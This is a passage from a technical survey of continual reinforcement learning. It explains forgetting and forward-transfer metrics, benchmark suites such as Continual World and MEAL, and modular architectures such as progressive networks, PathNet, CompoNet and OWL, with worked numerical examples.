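| The same average for an agent trained from scratch | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

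Many later studies take their definitions from Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues (2021), in *Continual World*. Average performance is the mean score on all N tasks at the end of the sequence, time T:

P = (1/N) Σ p_i(T)

Here that is (0.5 + 0.7 + 0.9) / 3 = 0.70.

Forgetting on task i is the score at the end of training on that task minus the score at the end of the sequence:

F_i = p_i(end of task i) − p_i(T)

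The agent's forgetting is 0.2 on task 1 and 0.1 on task 2. Forgetting on task 3 is zero because no task follows it. The average over the three tasks is 0.10.

Forward transfer depends on how quickly the agent learns. Let A_i be the agent's average score during its training on task i, which is the area under its learning curve divided by the number of steps. Let B_i be the same quantity for the agent trained from scratch. Then

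FT_i = (A_i − B_i) / (1 − B_i)

Unlike TouchStream's relative gain, this formula divides by the baseline's remaining room for improvement. Transfer is 0 for task 1, 0.05 / 0.50 = 0.10 for task 2, and 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.50 for task 3, so the average is 0.20.

Pan and colleagues exclude the last task when they average forgetting and the first task when they average transfer. Under their definitions, the same agent has forgetting of 0.15 and forward transfer of 0.30.

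Is 0.20 a good result? Wołczyk and colleagues compare forward transfer with a reference value. They train a fresh agent on one task j, continue its training on another task i, and record the forward transfer, FT(j, i). Once they have done this for every pair, they pick the most helpful earlier task for each position in the sequence:

RT = (1/N) Σ max FT(j, i)

The sum runs from the second task to the last, and the maximum is over all tasks j before i. Suppose task 1 gives a transfer of 0.2 to task 2 and 0.3 to task 3, while task 2 gives 0.6 to task 3. The reference transfer is then (0.2 + 0.6) / 3, or about 0.27. The agent's transfer of 0.20 is lower, so it would have done better to start each task from a copy of the earlier network that transfers best to it.

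An agent can exceed the reference by combining knowledge from several tasks. The reference also depends on training details. Wołczyk and colleagues found that even transfer from a task to itself was sometimes small, because their agent emptied its replay buffer at every task switch and refilled it with random actions.

### What the test suites vary

Continual World uses a simulated robot arm. Its CW10 sequence has ten tasks, including hammering, closing a faucet, pulling with a stick and unplugging a peg, and CW20 runs through the same ten twice. The agent trains for a million steps on each task. The arm, its actions and the format of the observations stay the same, while the objects and the goal change. Continual World orders the tasks so that forward transfer will vary a lot along the sequence. CW20 is a good test of memory because an agent that remembers a task should learn it faster the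 second time.

The reference transfer on CW20 was 0.46 in the original study. *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Modulating Masks* reported in 2022 that the first version of the robot tasks had faulty reward functions, which a second version fixed. *Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning* repeated the calculation with the second version and got −0.06. The corrected rewards are one possible reason for the difference. An agent with no forward transfer would score 0, which is above the second reference but far below the first, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

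*CORA* (Powers, Xing and colleagues, 2021) combines four kinds of environment. One sequence has six Atari games that look and play differently. Another has six Procgen games, whose levels are generated by a program, so the agent can be tested on levels it has never seen. A third has 15 pairs of MiniHack navigation tasks, each with one version for training and another, usually harder, for testing. These tasks share the same graphics, so they are hard to tell apart. The last group, CHORES, uses a realistic home simulator in which the room, the chore or the object changes between tasks and a picture shows the agent its goal. Agents scored so low on CHORES that Powers and colleagues consider the forgetting and transfer figures less meaningful there.

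Unrelated games offer little to transfer. *Self-Composing Policies* instead uses built-in modes of individual games, ten from *Space Invaders* and seven from *Freeway*. The reference transfer was 0.70 for *Space Invaders* and 0.67 for *Freeway*, so there was a lot to reuse.

The CT-graph, or configurable tree graph, is useful for studying direct conflicts between tasks. The agent moves through a tree of decision points and earns a reward at only one leaf. Two decisions with two branches each give four leaves and therefore four tasks, all with the same states. MiniGrid sequences use small grid worlds where the agent typically sees only nearby cells. Walls, doors, keys, lava and goals can differ from task to task.

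COOM separates changes in appearance from changes in objective. In its cross-domain sequences, the agent always hunts monsters, but the textures, enemies and obstacles change. In its cross-objective sequences, the agent may have to chase enemies in one task and hide from them in another. Both types come in lengths of 4, 8 and 16 tasks, and the eight-task cross-objective sequence also has a harder version.

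According to *MEAL* (Tomilin, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2025), most studies of continual reinforcement learning use only 3 to 10 tasks. In the *MEAL* suite, two or more agents cook and deliver soup together in program-generated kitchens, and they can go through 100 kitchens in a few hours on a single graphics processor. Researchers can also change an agent's partners instead of its kitchen. *MEAL* reports that long sequences expose failures that short ones miss, and that the ranking of methods can change.

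Continual World is still one of the most widely used suites in 2026. *Principled Fast and Meta Knowledge Learners for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests agents on sequences from the same collection of robot tasks. In *CRoSS*, Denker (2026) modelled one of several new suites on Continual World, using a seven-jointed arm that reaches for targets. The other robot in CRoSS has two wheels and follows lines or pushes objects.

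Much of the newer work concerns vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. *CRL-VLA* (2026) trains one by reinforcement learning on tasks from LIBERO, a suite of robot manipulation tasks. But not all LIBERO results come from reinforcement learning. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) uses four LIBERO sequences and trains on recorded data, so its agents never have to explore. *A Continual Offline Reinforcement Learning Benchmark for Navigation Tasks* (Kobanda, Maillard and Portelas, 2025) also uses recorded data, from video-game navigation.

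### How the scores can mislead

An agent can have a low forgetting score because it learned little in the first place, so the score means little without the scores that the agent reached at the end of each task's training. On COOM's hardest sequence, EWC and a simpler penalty on all weight changes both had zero forgetting, but their average performance was 0.07 and 0.10. In one sequence in *Principled Fast and Meta Knowledge Learners*, a baseline had less forgetting than sequential fine-tuning (0.10 against 0.48) but also lower average performance (0.02 against 0.07).

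Forward transfer divides by one minus the baseline's average performance, so the same gap between agent and baseline counts for more when the baseline is strong. If the baseline averages 0.95 and the agent 0.55, forward transfer is −0.40 / 0.05 = −8. If the baseline averages 0.50 and the agent 0.10, it is −0.8. Because performance is capped at 1, forward transfer can never exceed 1, so good results on other tasks cannot easily make up for a very bad one. For example, nine tasks at +0.5 and one at −8 average −0.35. Wołczyk and colleagues avoided tasks where the baseline is perfect from the start, because the formula would then divide by zero.

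The problem is worse in MEAL. Scores there are relative to the best one cook could do alone, so a good team can score above 1, but the formula still divides by one minus the baseline. If the baseline averages 1.2 and the agent 1.5, forward transfer is 0.3 / −0.2 = −1.5, even though the agent learned faster. *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026) avoids the division by subtracting the single-task score from the agent's score at the end of training. That measure is stable, but it ignores how quickly the agent learned.

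The baseline can also be weak. If researchers tune the agent more carefully than the baseline, some of the difference in performance will look like transfer.

"Forward transfer" has other meanings too. Powers and colleagues compare an agent's score on a task before training on it with an untrained agent's score, because a separate baseline for each task would roughly double the computation. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) also uses scores from before training, and includes tasks that never appear in the sequence. *Benchmarking World Models for Continual Learning on Compositional Tasks* (2026) measures learning speed, but only on a final task that combines the earlier ones. In the worked example, transfer for task 3 is 0.50 when measured by learning speed, but would be 0.20 when measured by the score before training, assuming an untrained agent scores zero.

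The amount of forgetting measured depends on which earlier score is used as the baseline. In the example, the score on task 1 rose from 0.7 to 0.9 while the agent trained on task 2, then fell to 0.5. Continual World's formula measures the loss from the end of training on task 1, which gives 0.2. CORA measures it from the best earlier score, which gives 0.4. It then divides the loss by the highest score in the run and multiplies by ten, giving about 4.4. In MEAL, Tomilin and colleagues divide each drop by the score at the end of the task's training, so a fall from 0.2 to 0.1 counts as much as one from 0.8 to 0.4. They also average the drops over the rest of the sequence, giving more weight to early ones.

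Some studies report backward transfer, which is usually a task's final score minus its score just after training on that task. Forgetting then appears as a negative number, here −0.15 on average for the first two tasks. Pan and colleagues use this convention, as does *CRL-VLA*. In *Benchmarking World Models for Continual Learning on Compositional Tasks*, lower backward transfer means less forgetting, so readers need to check the sign convention before comparing results.

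### Help that a deployed agent would not get

Continual World's observations do not identify the task. The agent has a separate output layer for each task, and the task label determines which one it uses. In a modular agent, such a label replaces some of the decisions the switching controller would otherwise make. Task boundaries also help, because the agent can use them to decide when to freeze a module and add another. Suppose an agent with frozen modules scores 0.80 when it receives the label and 0.55 when it has to choose a module itself. Its skills are intact in both tests, so the 0.25 difference comes from poor module choices. A study that reports only the first score does not test the controller.

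Tuning can let information about later tasks influence training. Wołczyk and colleagues followed common practice and chose their training settings to maximize average performance at the end of the sequence. The strength of an EWC penalty chosen this way already reflects results on all 20 tasks. A deployed agent goes through its tasks only once, so its designers cannot go back and pick a better penalty. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) regard this kind of tuning as a leak of information. Researchers can reduce the leak by choosing settings on one group of sequences and reporting results on another.

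Memory and computation matter especially for modular agents, because an agent can avoid forgetting by storing a complete network for every task, provided it knows which network to load. Pan and colleagues found no standard measure of memory and computation use. Different studies report the final size of the network, the size of the replay buffer, training time, the computation needed for each action, or the number of steps needed to reach a target score. *Physical AI* (2026) recommends comparing methods on the same task sequences and with the same storage budgets. Without equal budgets, an agent may score higher only because it had more storage.

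### A stricter protocol

In October 2026, Meinert and colleagues proposed a protocol that removes much of this help. Under it, the agent receives no task labels or boundary signals, though a person may still tell it what outcome they want. The agent runs continuously, with no resets that restore an earlier state or undo the effects of its actions. It also keeps learning throughout, so new experience can always change its later behavior.

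Resets let an agent practice the same situation repeatedly, get it out of bad positions and replace anything it has used up. Without them, a mistake can leave the agent with fewer opportunities for the rest of its life.

This protocol is the first of ten criteria:

1. The agent learns continuously without task signals or resets.
2. It keeps useful skills and remains able to learn, revise and relearn.
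3. It stays within stated limits on storage, network size and computation.
4. It organizes reusable computations at several levels and spends more effort on harder problems.
5. It controls what it observes and how closely it examines it.
6. It retains information for long periods and can connect an outcome to a much earlier action.
7. It learns things before any reward depends on them and uses them when one does.
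8. It keeps improving a model that predicts the results of possible actions and how uncertain those predictions are.
9. It weighs delays, competing goals and rare but serious risks, and can change those priorities.
10. It builds plans from reusable smaller plans and can coordinate several that overlap.

Meinert and colleagues know of no published evaluation in which one agent meets all ten. They reviewed only a selection of the literature and may have missed one, but the standard suites could not have produced it. Continual World and COOM let the agent learn during the sequence, but they supply task signals and reset the environment after every episode. Some agents in CORA work without task signals, but their environments still reset between episodes.

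A few smaller experiments do satisfy the first criterion. In one, an agent collected items in an endless grid world while their rewards changed without warning. In another, simulated robots had to adapt to new target speeds without stopping, although they were given the current reward function.

OWL, the agent with a separate output layer for each task, can use rewards to work out which layer to use during testing. But it needs to know the task boundaries during training, and it grows with every task, so Meinert and colleagues judge that it fails the first and third criteria.

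The ten criteria are the researchers' own view of what a long-lived agent should do. The researchers acknowledge that an agent might learn continually without meeting all ten, and that meeting all ten would not prove it can keep learning indefinitely. Several criteria, such as the agent controlling its own sensors, have little to do with whether task modules prevent forgetting. The first three matter most for that question.

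Meinert and colleagues also propose a test world in which an agent eats colored beans to maintain its food and water levels while following a moving band of light for reward. A salty bean immediately adds 10 to the food level and takes 10 from the water level ten steps later, so the agent does better if it picks up a water-restoring bean first. The same kind of bean can have different colors in different regions, but a given color always has the same effect. An agent that returns to an old region therefore benefits from remembering what it learned there.

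Meinert and colleagues have not yet compared any agents in this world or decided how long a test should last. Their proposed scores do not cover the third, fourth and fifth criteria, which require information about the agent's internal workings and use of resources. Even if a test allows only one life, developers could have trained the agent beforehand on thousands of similar worlds, so the researchers ask them to disclose all earlier training and tuning.

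## How can a new module build on old ones?

Training a separate network from scratch for every task avoids forgetting, but forward transfer is then zero by definition. To learn faster than that, a new module has to reuse something from the old ones, such as their hidden features, the actions they output, their weights, whole skills that run for many steps, or parts that several tasks share.

### Hidden features

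Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Progressive Neural Networks*, give each task its own network, which they call a column. The agent trains the first column in the usual way and freezes it. For the next task it adds a column with random weights, and each layer of the new column reads the previous layer of every column, old and new:

new layer = ReLU( W × (previous layer, new column) + Σ Uⱼ × (previous layer, old column j) )

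W holds the weights within the new column, and Uⱼ holds the weights of the sideways connections from old column j. Suppose a unit receives an activation of 1 from its own column with a weight of 0.5, and an activation of 3 from an old column with a weight of 0.2. Its output is (0.5 × 1) + (0.2 × 3) = 1.1. If the old feature is useless for the new task, training can move the sideways weight to zero, which leaves an output of 0.5. The connections run only from old columns to new ones, so the new column can't disturb an old skill.

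Activations in different columns can have very different scales, so Rusu and colleagues put an adapter on the sideways connections. The adapter multiplies the activations from old columns by a learned scaling factor and then compresses them to the size of a single layer.

"Progressive Neural Networks" trained columns on up to three Atari games (*Pong*, *River Raid* and *Seaquest*) and then added a column for one of 12 other games. It measured the area under the learning curve as a percentage of that for a single column trained only on the new game. Progressive networks averaged 132% with one earlier column and 141% with three. Fine-tuning the whole network averaged 133%, so the main benefit of a single earlier column was that the network could still play the old game. Progressive networks learned more consistently, with positive transfer in 8 of the 12 games and negative transfer in 2, whereas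 fine-tuning had positive transfer in only 5.

A control experiment shows that the old features mattered. When Rusu and colleagues replaced the trained column with a frozen column of random weights, the Atari average fell to 96%. Progressive networks had a higher average in a set of 3D mazes, at 491%, but the median was 115%, against 108% with a random column. A few pairs of mazes must account for most of that average.

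The researchers also measured which old features the new column relied on. When a network that had learned *Pong* was trained on a mirror-image version, it reused the old visual layers but had to relearn most of the layer above them, because the ball and paddle were now in different places. Sideways connections at every layer make this partial reuse possible.

Progressive networks connect every old column to the new one. Fernando, Banarse and colleagues (2017), in *PathNet*, instead search for the parts worth reusing. Their network for video games is a grid, usually with four layers of ten small modules each. A path through the grid uses up to four modules per layer and adds up their outputs before passing them to the next layer. The search works as follows:

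1. Each of 64 workers starts with a random path and plays ten episodes. It trains only the modules on its path, by gradient descent, and records the total reward.
2. The worker compares its total with those of 20 others chosen at random. If any of them did at least as well, the worker copies the best one's path with small random changes. Otherwise it keeps its own.
3. Over time the workers converge on one path. When the task ends, the agent freezes the modules on the best path and resets all the others to random weights.
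4. For the next task, the search starts again with new random paths and a new output layer. The frozen path stays switched on, and the random changes can also bring its modules into new paths.

Without the reset in step 3, transfer was no better than with fine-tuning.

Fernando and colleagues tested PathNet on 36 pairs of Atari games. On the second game, the area under PathNet's learning curve was on average 1.33 times that of a network trained from scratch, compared with 1.16 times for fine-tuning. Much of the gain comes from one pair, *River Raid* followed by *Robotank*, where PathNet's ratio was 6.86. Without that pair, the averages fall to about 1.17 and 1.05. The ratios also come from the best run in a search over training settings, which gives PathNet an advantage because the researchers tried 243 settings for it and 45 for the networks they compared it with.

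Searching for the best path through the modules becomes harder as the number of modules grows. Ten modules in each of four layers already allow 10,000 paths with one module per layer. Veniat, Denoyer and Ranzato (2020), in *Efficient Continual Learning with Modular Networks and Task-Driven Priors*, narrow the search for image classification. They pass the new task's images through each old path and pick the one whose features best separate the new categories. The new path must follow the old one up to some layer and use only new modules after that, which leaves five options in a four-layer network. This shortcut assumes that related tasks need the same early processing and differ mainly in how they use the result.

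### Actions

CompoNet passes on much less information. In *Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Malagón, Ceberio and Lozano design it so that each new module receives the current state and the action outputs of all earlier modules, but not their hidden layers. In *Space Invaders*, each earlier module supplies six probabilities.

They designed the module for three cases. An old policy may already solve the new task, the solution may be some combination of old policies that depends on the state, or the old policies may be no help at all. Each module has three parts:

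- **Output attention head.** This part proposes an action based on the old policies. It computes a query from the current state and a key for each old policy, and a softmax turns the matches between them into weights. The proposal is the weighted average of the old policies' outputs. Each key depends on what the policy currently recommends and on its position in the sequence, so the head can learn to favor a particular module.
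- **Input attention head.** This part collects information for the internal policy. It weights the proposal and the old outputs in a similar way, but puts them through a learned transformation, so the result doesn't have to be an action.
- **Internal policy.** This is a small network that reads the state and the collected information. The module adds its output to the proposal and rescales the sum if necessary.

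In symbols, with q for the query, kⱼ for the key of old policy j, φⱼ for that policy's output and n for the length of the query:

pⱼ = softmax( q · kⱼ / √n )

output = Σ pⱼ φⱼ + internal policy

Suppose policy A gives three actions probabilities of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and policy B gives them (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). With weights of 0.88 for A and 0.12 for B, the proposal is their weighted average, about (0.63, 0.19, 0.18). If A already solves the task, the internal policy can output zeros and leave the proposal unchanged. If the third action is the right one, the internal policy can add (−0.6, 0, 0.6) to get (0.03, 0.19, 0.78). When no old policy helps, the internal policy can learn to override the proposal in every state.

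Malagón and colleagues tested the two extreme cases in *Space Invaders*, using dummy modules that output random action probabilities at every step. In one test, the new module had access to four dummies and one module that already solved the task. The output head gave most of its weight to the useful module, and the agent learned faster than from scratch, even when the number of dummies rose to 511. In the other test, all five old modules were dummies. The agent learned about as quickly as one starting from scratch, both attention heads spread their weight evenly, and the internal policy soon determined the output alone.

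Another test shows what the input head does. The researchers took the module that solved the task and shifted its probabilities by one action, so that an agent copying it would press the wrong button. The complete CompoNet module still learned much faster than an agent starting from scratch, but it lost this advantage when the input head was removed.

The dummy policies are a rather easy test of whether CompoNet can ignore unhelpful outputs. Their outputs don't depend on the state, whereas a real policy from a conflicting task can be wrong in the same way every time the agent reaches a certain state.

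### Weights

Masks let a new module reuse old choices about which connections to switch on. In *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Modulating Masks*, Ben-Iwhiwhu, Nath and colleagues give each task a scored mask, as in Nath and colleagues' later agent, over a backbone of random weights that they never train. If W is a layer's weight matrix and M is the mask, a matrix of ones and zeros, the layer computes

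y = (W ⊙ M) x

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. Only the scores change during training. The cutoff that turns them into ones and zeros has no useful slope, so the training algorithm treats that step as if it had a slope of 1.

To reuse old masks, the agent mixes their scores with a new set:

S = β_new S_new + Σ βᵢ Sᵢ

A softmax produces each layer's mixing weights β. The agent trains these weights together with the new scores while the old scores stay frozen.

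The masks' starting weights affect how quickly the agent learns. Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues compared giving every mask an equal share of the mixture with reserving half of it for the new mask. With equal shares, the new mask gets only 10% after nine tasks. On eight CT-graph tasks, average forward transfer was 0.46 with equal shares and 0.67 with half reserved. On ten MiniGrid tasks, it was −0.25 with equal shares and 0.27 with half reserved.

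That order reversed on a series of increasingly deep CT-graphs. In the deepest ones, an agent acting at random would find the reward about once in 177,147 episodes. Only the agent with equal shares learned all eight tasks. Its stronger preference for old behavior probably took it far enough into the tree to find rewards it would otherwise have missed.

It is less clear how much the learned mixture selects useful masks. After training on the CT-graph and MiniGrid tasks, the mixing weights for old and new masks were similar. Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues take this as a sign that every earlier task was about equally useful. Another possibility is that most of the adaptation happened in the new scores, so the mixing weights did not need to change much. In Continual World, the weights varied much more, both between masks and between layers.

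### Whole skills

Old policies can also act for several steps at a time. Tessler, Givony and colleagues (2016), in *A Deep Hierarchical Approach to Lifelong Learning in Minecraft*, built an agent whose controller can choose either a one-step basic action, such as moving forward, or a stored skill. If it chooses a skill, the skill runs until it terminates, and then the controller chooses again.

The controller learns a value for each option. After a skill has run for k steps, the target for its value is

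y = r₀ + γ r₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹ rₖ₋₁ + γᵏ × (best value in the state where the skill ended)

where the r's are the rewards along the way and γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a skill takes three steps, each with a reward of −0.1, and ends in a state worth 1. With γ = 0.9, the target is −0.271 + 0.729, or about 0.46. A single update has carried information about the final state back over three steps. Skills also help with exploration, because one choice can take the agent all the way across a room.

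Tessler and colleagues first trained a skill for leaving a single room, then gave the agent a task with two rooms. An ordinary agent reached a success rate of 50%. The stored skill on its own, without any practice in the new rooms, succeeded 68% of the time. Adding a controller that learned when to use the skill raised the rate to 73% after the first round of training and 76% by the end, so most of the improvement came from having the skill rather than from learning when to use it.

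In a harder task with three rooms, the agent was rewarded only after it got past obstacles, picked up a block, broke a door and put the block in the right place. The ordinary agent never solved it, but an agent with the same learning algorithm and four stored skills succeeded 91% of the time. Compressing the four skills into one network made each less reliable on its own. Success at breaking the door, for example, fell from 100% to 78.5%. The agent that used the compressed network still solved the three-room task 94% of the time.

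One reason is that the controller could correct the skills' mistakes by using basic actions. The rooms differed slightly from those the skills were trained in, and by the end the agent used skills only about 20% of the time and basic actions for the rest. A controller limited to the old skills could not have made these corrections. Tessler and colleagues chose and trained the skills in advance, however, so their experiments do not show whether an agent could build up a useful collection by itself.

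### Shared parts

*Modular Lifelong Reinforcement Learning via Neural Composition* (Mendez, van Seijen and Eaton, 2022) uses modules that each solve part of a task. The agent accumulates these modules and combines them to learn later tasks faster. The survey *How to Reuse and Compose Knowledge for a Lifetime of Tasks* (2022) illustrates composition with four modules that detect cats, detect dogs, count animals and find the largest animal. Pairing either detector with either of the other two modules covers four tasks. A system that has learned to count cats and to find the largest dog already has the modules it needs to count dogs.

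This kind of sharing brings back the risk of forgetting. If training on a new task changes the counting module, the agent's behavior changes on every earlier task that used it. Mendez and colleagues therefore use replay to retain old skills. Freezing shared parts, as Veniat and colleagues do, avoids the need for replay but prevents later learning from improving performance on old tasks.

Learning modules and how to combine them at the same time is difficult. Khetarpal and colleagues call this a "chicken and egg" problem. The best way to combine modules depends on what each one does, and what each one should learn depends on how the agent combines them. The modules and their combinations both keep changing during training, even if the environment doesn't.

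### Comparison with saved copies

A much simpler way to reuse old knowledge without losing it is to start each task with the previous network's weights, fine-tune all of them, and save a copy of the result. Rusu and colleagues considered this in 2016 but objected that the agent still has to decide which copy to start from. Malagón and colleagues included it in their comparison, always starting from the most recent network.

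They tested all the methods on the 20 robot-arm tasks of Continual World (using the second version of the Meta-World environments) and on the game modes of *Space Invaders* and *Freeway*. Every agent received the task label. PackNet, one of the other methods, reserves a share of a single network for each task. Each table cell gives average performance at the end of the sequence, followed by forward transfer.

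| Method | Meta-World | Space Invaders | Freeway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 0.03 / −0.21 | 0.44 / 0.73 | 0.15 / 0.64 |
| Fine-tuning with saved copies | 0.37 / −0.21 | 0.99 / 0.73 | 0.81 / 0.64 |
| Progressive networks | 0.41 / −0.04 | 0.71 / 0.10 | 0.47 / 0.30 |
| PackNet | 0.24 / −0.67 | 0.63 / 0.36 | 0.51 / 0.31 |
| CompoNet | 0.42 / 0.01 | 0.99 / 0.74 | 0.94 / 0.80 |

CompoNet has the best or joint best score in every column, and it scores far higher than progressive networks and PackNet in both games. Saved copies, which have no learned connections between modules, tie with CompoNet in *Space Invaders* and beat progressive networks and PackNet in both games.

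On Meta-World, the difference between 0.42 and 0.37 is too small to mean much, given standard deviations of 0.49 and 0.48. These are close to the maximum possible for scores between 0 and 1, which suggests that results were mostly near-complete successes or failures. On two of the ten different tasks, no method succeeded consistently. CompoNet had better forward transfer than saved copies, 0.01 against −0.21, but this also varied widely, with standard deviations of 0.14 and 0.38.

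The tie in *Space Invaders* could hide a small difference. Malagón and colleagues counted a game as a success if its score reached 90% of the average final score across all methods, so two agents that nearly always reach this threshold have about the same success rate even if one scores more points. But the two tied agents also had almost the same forward transfer, which means they reached the threshold about equally quickly.

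The best evidence for CompoNet comes from the game *Freeway*. The player is rewarded only when a chicken gets all the way across a busy road, so an agent that starts with random actions may wait a long time for its first reward. When Malagón and colleagues removed the output attention head, which gives a new module direct access to old modules' actions, performance dropped in every *Freeway* task after the first but hardly changed in *Space Invaders*. This access therefore seems to help most when rewards are rare.

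Even this result may overstate CompoNet's advantage. The agent with saved copies got a new, random output layer at the start of every task, so it kept its visual features but no longer tended to cross the road. All the *Freeway* tasks use the same three actions, so the agent could have kept its old output layer. Malagón and colleagues did not report that variant, so it is unclear how much of the 0.13 gap would remain.

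CompoNet also benefits from weight copying, since in both games the image-processing part of each new module starts with the previous module's weights. Some of CompoNet's transfer may therefore have the same source as the saved copies' transfer, which would explain why removing the output head made so little difference in *Space Invaders*.

Saved copies also take less computation to run. The agent runs one network at each step, however many tasks it has learned, whereas CompoNet has to run every earlier module in turn. Both need more storage with each task. A new modular design should at least outperform saved copies, because otherwise its extra connections add nothing beyond what fine-tuning provides.

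### How frozen modules can do harm

A frozen module keeps its own skill but can still slow learning on a new task. PathNet learned *Star Gunner* much more slowly after any of the three earlier games than from scratch, with ratios between 0.25 and 0.50. Fine-tuning was similarly slow after *River Raid* and *Seaquest*, so freezing can't fully explain the slowdown. After *Pong*, however, fine-tuning did almost no harm (0.95), while PathNet's ratio was 0.50. This may be partly because PathNet always keeps the old path active, so new modules have to compensate for outputs they can't turn off.

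In reinforcement learning, a bad starting policy also affects what the agent experiences. Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues guided agents along the correct route through a new CT-graph task before training and recorded the probability of each action. The agent with equal shares for all masks strongly preferred the right action at some steps and the wrong one at others, where the new task conflicted with old ones. An EWC agent with a new output layer instead gave every action the same probability.

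Suppose an agent needs seven correct actions in a row, with three to choose from each time. Acting at random, it succeeds about once in 2,187 episodes. Now suppose old modules raise the probability of the correct action to 0.9 at five steps but lower it to 0.05 at the other two. The agent succeeds about once in 680 episodes, so the old modules still help overall. If they instead lower it to 0.01 at those two steps, the agent succeeds only about once in 17,000 episodes. A few confident mistakes can cancel out a lot of useful knowledge, and the agent can't correct them until it finds a reward.

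Reserving half of the mixture for the new mask weakens this bias, which may be why it worked better on the ordinary CT-graph and MiniGrid tasks. It didn't solve the problem in Continual World, where forward transfer averaged −0.33 with equal shares and −0.61 with half reserved, although these estimates come from only three runs and are very uncertain.

Reusing old features can also hinder learning. When Rusu and colleagues compared three-column progressive networks, transfer was worst in those that relied entirely on old visual features and best in those that added new ones. They suggest that old features might quickly lead training to a poor solution that small changes don't improve, or that the features might be good enough for a mediocre policy, so the agent stops exploring before it finds a better one. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, or show that relying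 on old features caused the poor results. Adding a column can sometimes avoid the negative transfer that fine-tuning causes, as it did when an agent moved from *Seaquest* to the very different *Gopher*.

A frozen module can also receive inputs unlike those it trained on. Rusu and colleagues saw a mild case of this with *Pong*. A network trained on noisy images could reuse all its visual layers on clean ones, but a network trained on clean images had to learn some new filters for noisy ones, probably because the old filters didn't work well on noisy images. Malagón and colleagues state that CompoNet requires the distribution of a module's inputs to stay the same once the module is frozen.

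Building on old modules is hard in a long sequence of tasks. If a new task looks different, an old CompoNet module may recommend actions that make no sense there. Later modules take those recommendations as part of their input, so they may receive combinations that never occurred in their training, and the errors can build up along the chain. These errors would not show up in a forgetting score, because every old module would still perform as well as before on its own task.

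## How does the controller choose modules when nobody names the task?

Every agent in the comparison above received the task label, so none had to work out which module an old task needed. Without the label, an agent has to detect when the task changes and recognize whether it has seen the current task before, so that it can reuse the right module instead of training another. If the task is new, the agent has to choose which old modules would help it learn.

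The protocol of Meinert and colleagues rules out task labels and boundaries, but even these are enough for only the first two decisions. Labeling a task as the twelfth doesn't show which of the first eleven it resembles.

### Giving control to the best predictor

*Multiple Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Doya, Samejima and colleagues, 2002) gives each module a controller that chooses actions and a model that predicts what will happen next. The better a module predicts, the more control it gets. The agent isn't told when the task changes or which task it faces. If the environment changes so that another module predicts best, control passes to that module. The same mechanism handles all three decisions at once, because the agent also reuses modules by blending them.

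A module's share of control is a softmax of the squared prediction errors:

λᵢ = exp(−eᵢ² / 2σ²) / Σ exp(−eⱼ² / 2σ²)

Here eᵢ is the distance between module i's prediction and what happened, and σ sets how strongly differences in error affect the shares. If two modules have errors of 1 and 2 and σ is 1, their shares are 0.82 and 0.18. With σ = 0.5, the first module's share rises above 0.99. The share also scales how much the module's controller and model learn from each step, so modules that don't fit the current situation change little.

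Prediction errors are noisy, and control could flicker between modules. Doya and colleagues reduce this by letting the previous shares influence the new ones. When the environment has a finite number of states, each module gives a probability to every possible next state, and its new share is proportional to

(previous share)^α × (probability it gave to the state that occurred)

with α between 0 and 1. Suppose modules A and B have shares of 0.9 and 0.1, and then something happens to which A gave a probability of 0.3 and B one of 0.6. Without the memory term, B would take over with a share of 0.67. With α = 0.5, A keeps 0.60. The cost is a slower response when the task really has changed.

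One of the two test problems was a hunt on a seven-by-seven grid whose edges wrap around. The prey moved diagonally, in one of four directions chosen at random for each trial, and the hunter saw only the prey's position relative to its own. A catch earned 10 points and each step cost 1. A single position doesn't reveal the direction, but modules that specialize in different directions predict different next positions. In the other problem, the agent had to swing up a pendulum whose physical properties varied.

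The formula's shares always add up to 1, so the agent can't conclude that none of its modules fits an entirely new task. With σ = 1 and errors of 5 and 6, both modules fit badly, yet the first gets more than 99% of the control. It also gets nearly all the training, which can overwrite what it had learned.

Another weakness is that the errors measure only how well a module predicts the next state. In the four-room world of Kessler and colleagues, two tasks have the same walls and movements and differ only in where the goal is. Modules for the two tasks would predict the next square equally well, so each would keep half the control.

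Judging each module against its own past record can fix the problem with new tasks. *Continual Learning via Local Module Composition* (Ostapenko, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2021) does this for image classification. In most layers, each module has a small companion network that tries to reconstruct the module's input, which works poorly for unfamiliar inputs. A softmax turns the reconstruction errors into weights for the modules. The system also tracks each module's usual error, and if an input is far from normal for every module in a layer, it adds a new one. It receives task labels during training but not during testing. On sequences of 30 and 100 tasks, it created many fewer modules than Veniat's path-search method, which always has the label, but was slightly less accurate. Ostapenko and colleagues conclude that choosing modules becomes much harder when there are many candidates.

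### OWL tries its heads and tracks their errors

During training, experimenters tell OWL, the agent that Kessler and colleagues built, when the task changes and which task comes next. OWL then trains a new output layer, or head, on top of shared layers that EWC protects, and it empties its replay buffer at every switch so that no head learns from another task's rewards. It has to recognize the task itself only during testing.

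It treats this as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who has to find the best of several slot machines by playing them. At every step OWL draws a head at random, lets it act, and scores it by its temporal-difference error. This error is the gap between the head's value estimate for a state and the reward received plus its discounted estimate for the next state. A small error earns a high score. OWL keeps a running tally for each head and updates only the one it used:

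tally ← tally + η × score / p

where p is the probability with which it chose that head. The new probabilities are proportional to exp(tally). With two equally likely heads and η = 0.1, a score of 4 raises the chosen head's probability from 0.50 to 0.69, while a score of 1 raises it only to 0.55.

In the simplest test, one task rewarded holding a pendulum at +90° and the other at −90°. A single network with a shared replay buffer learned to hold it at 0°, which is wrong for both. OWL learned both positions and did almost as well without the task label as with it.

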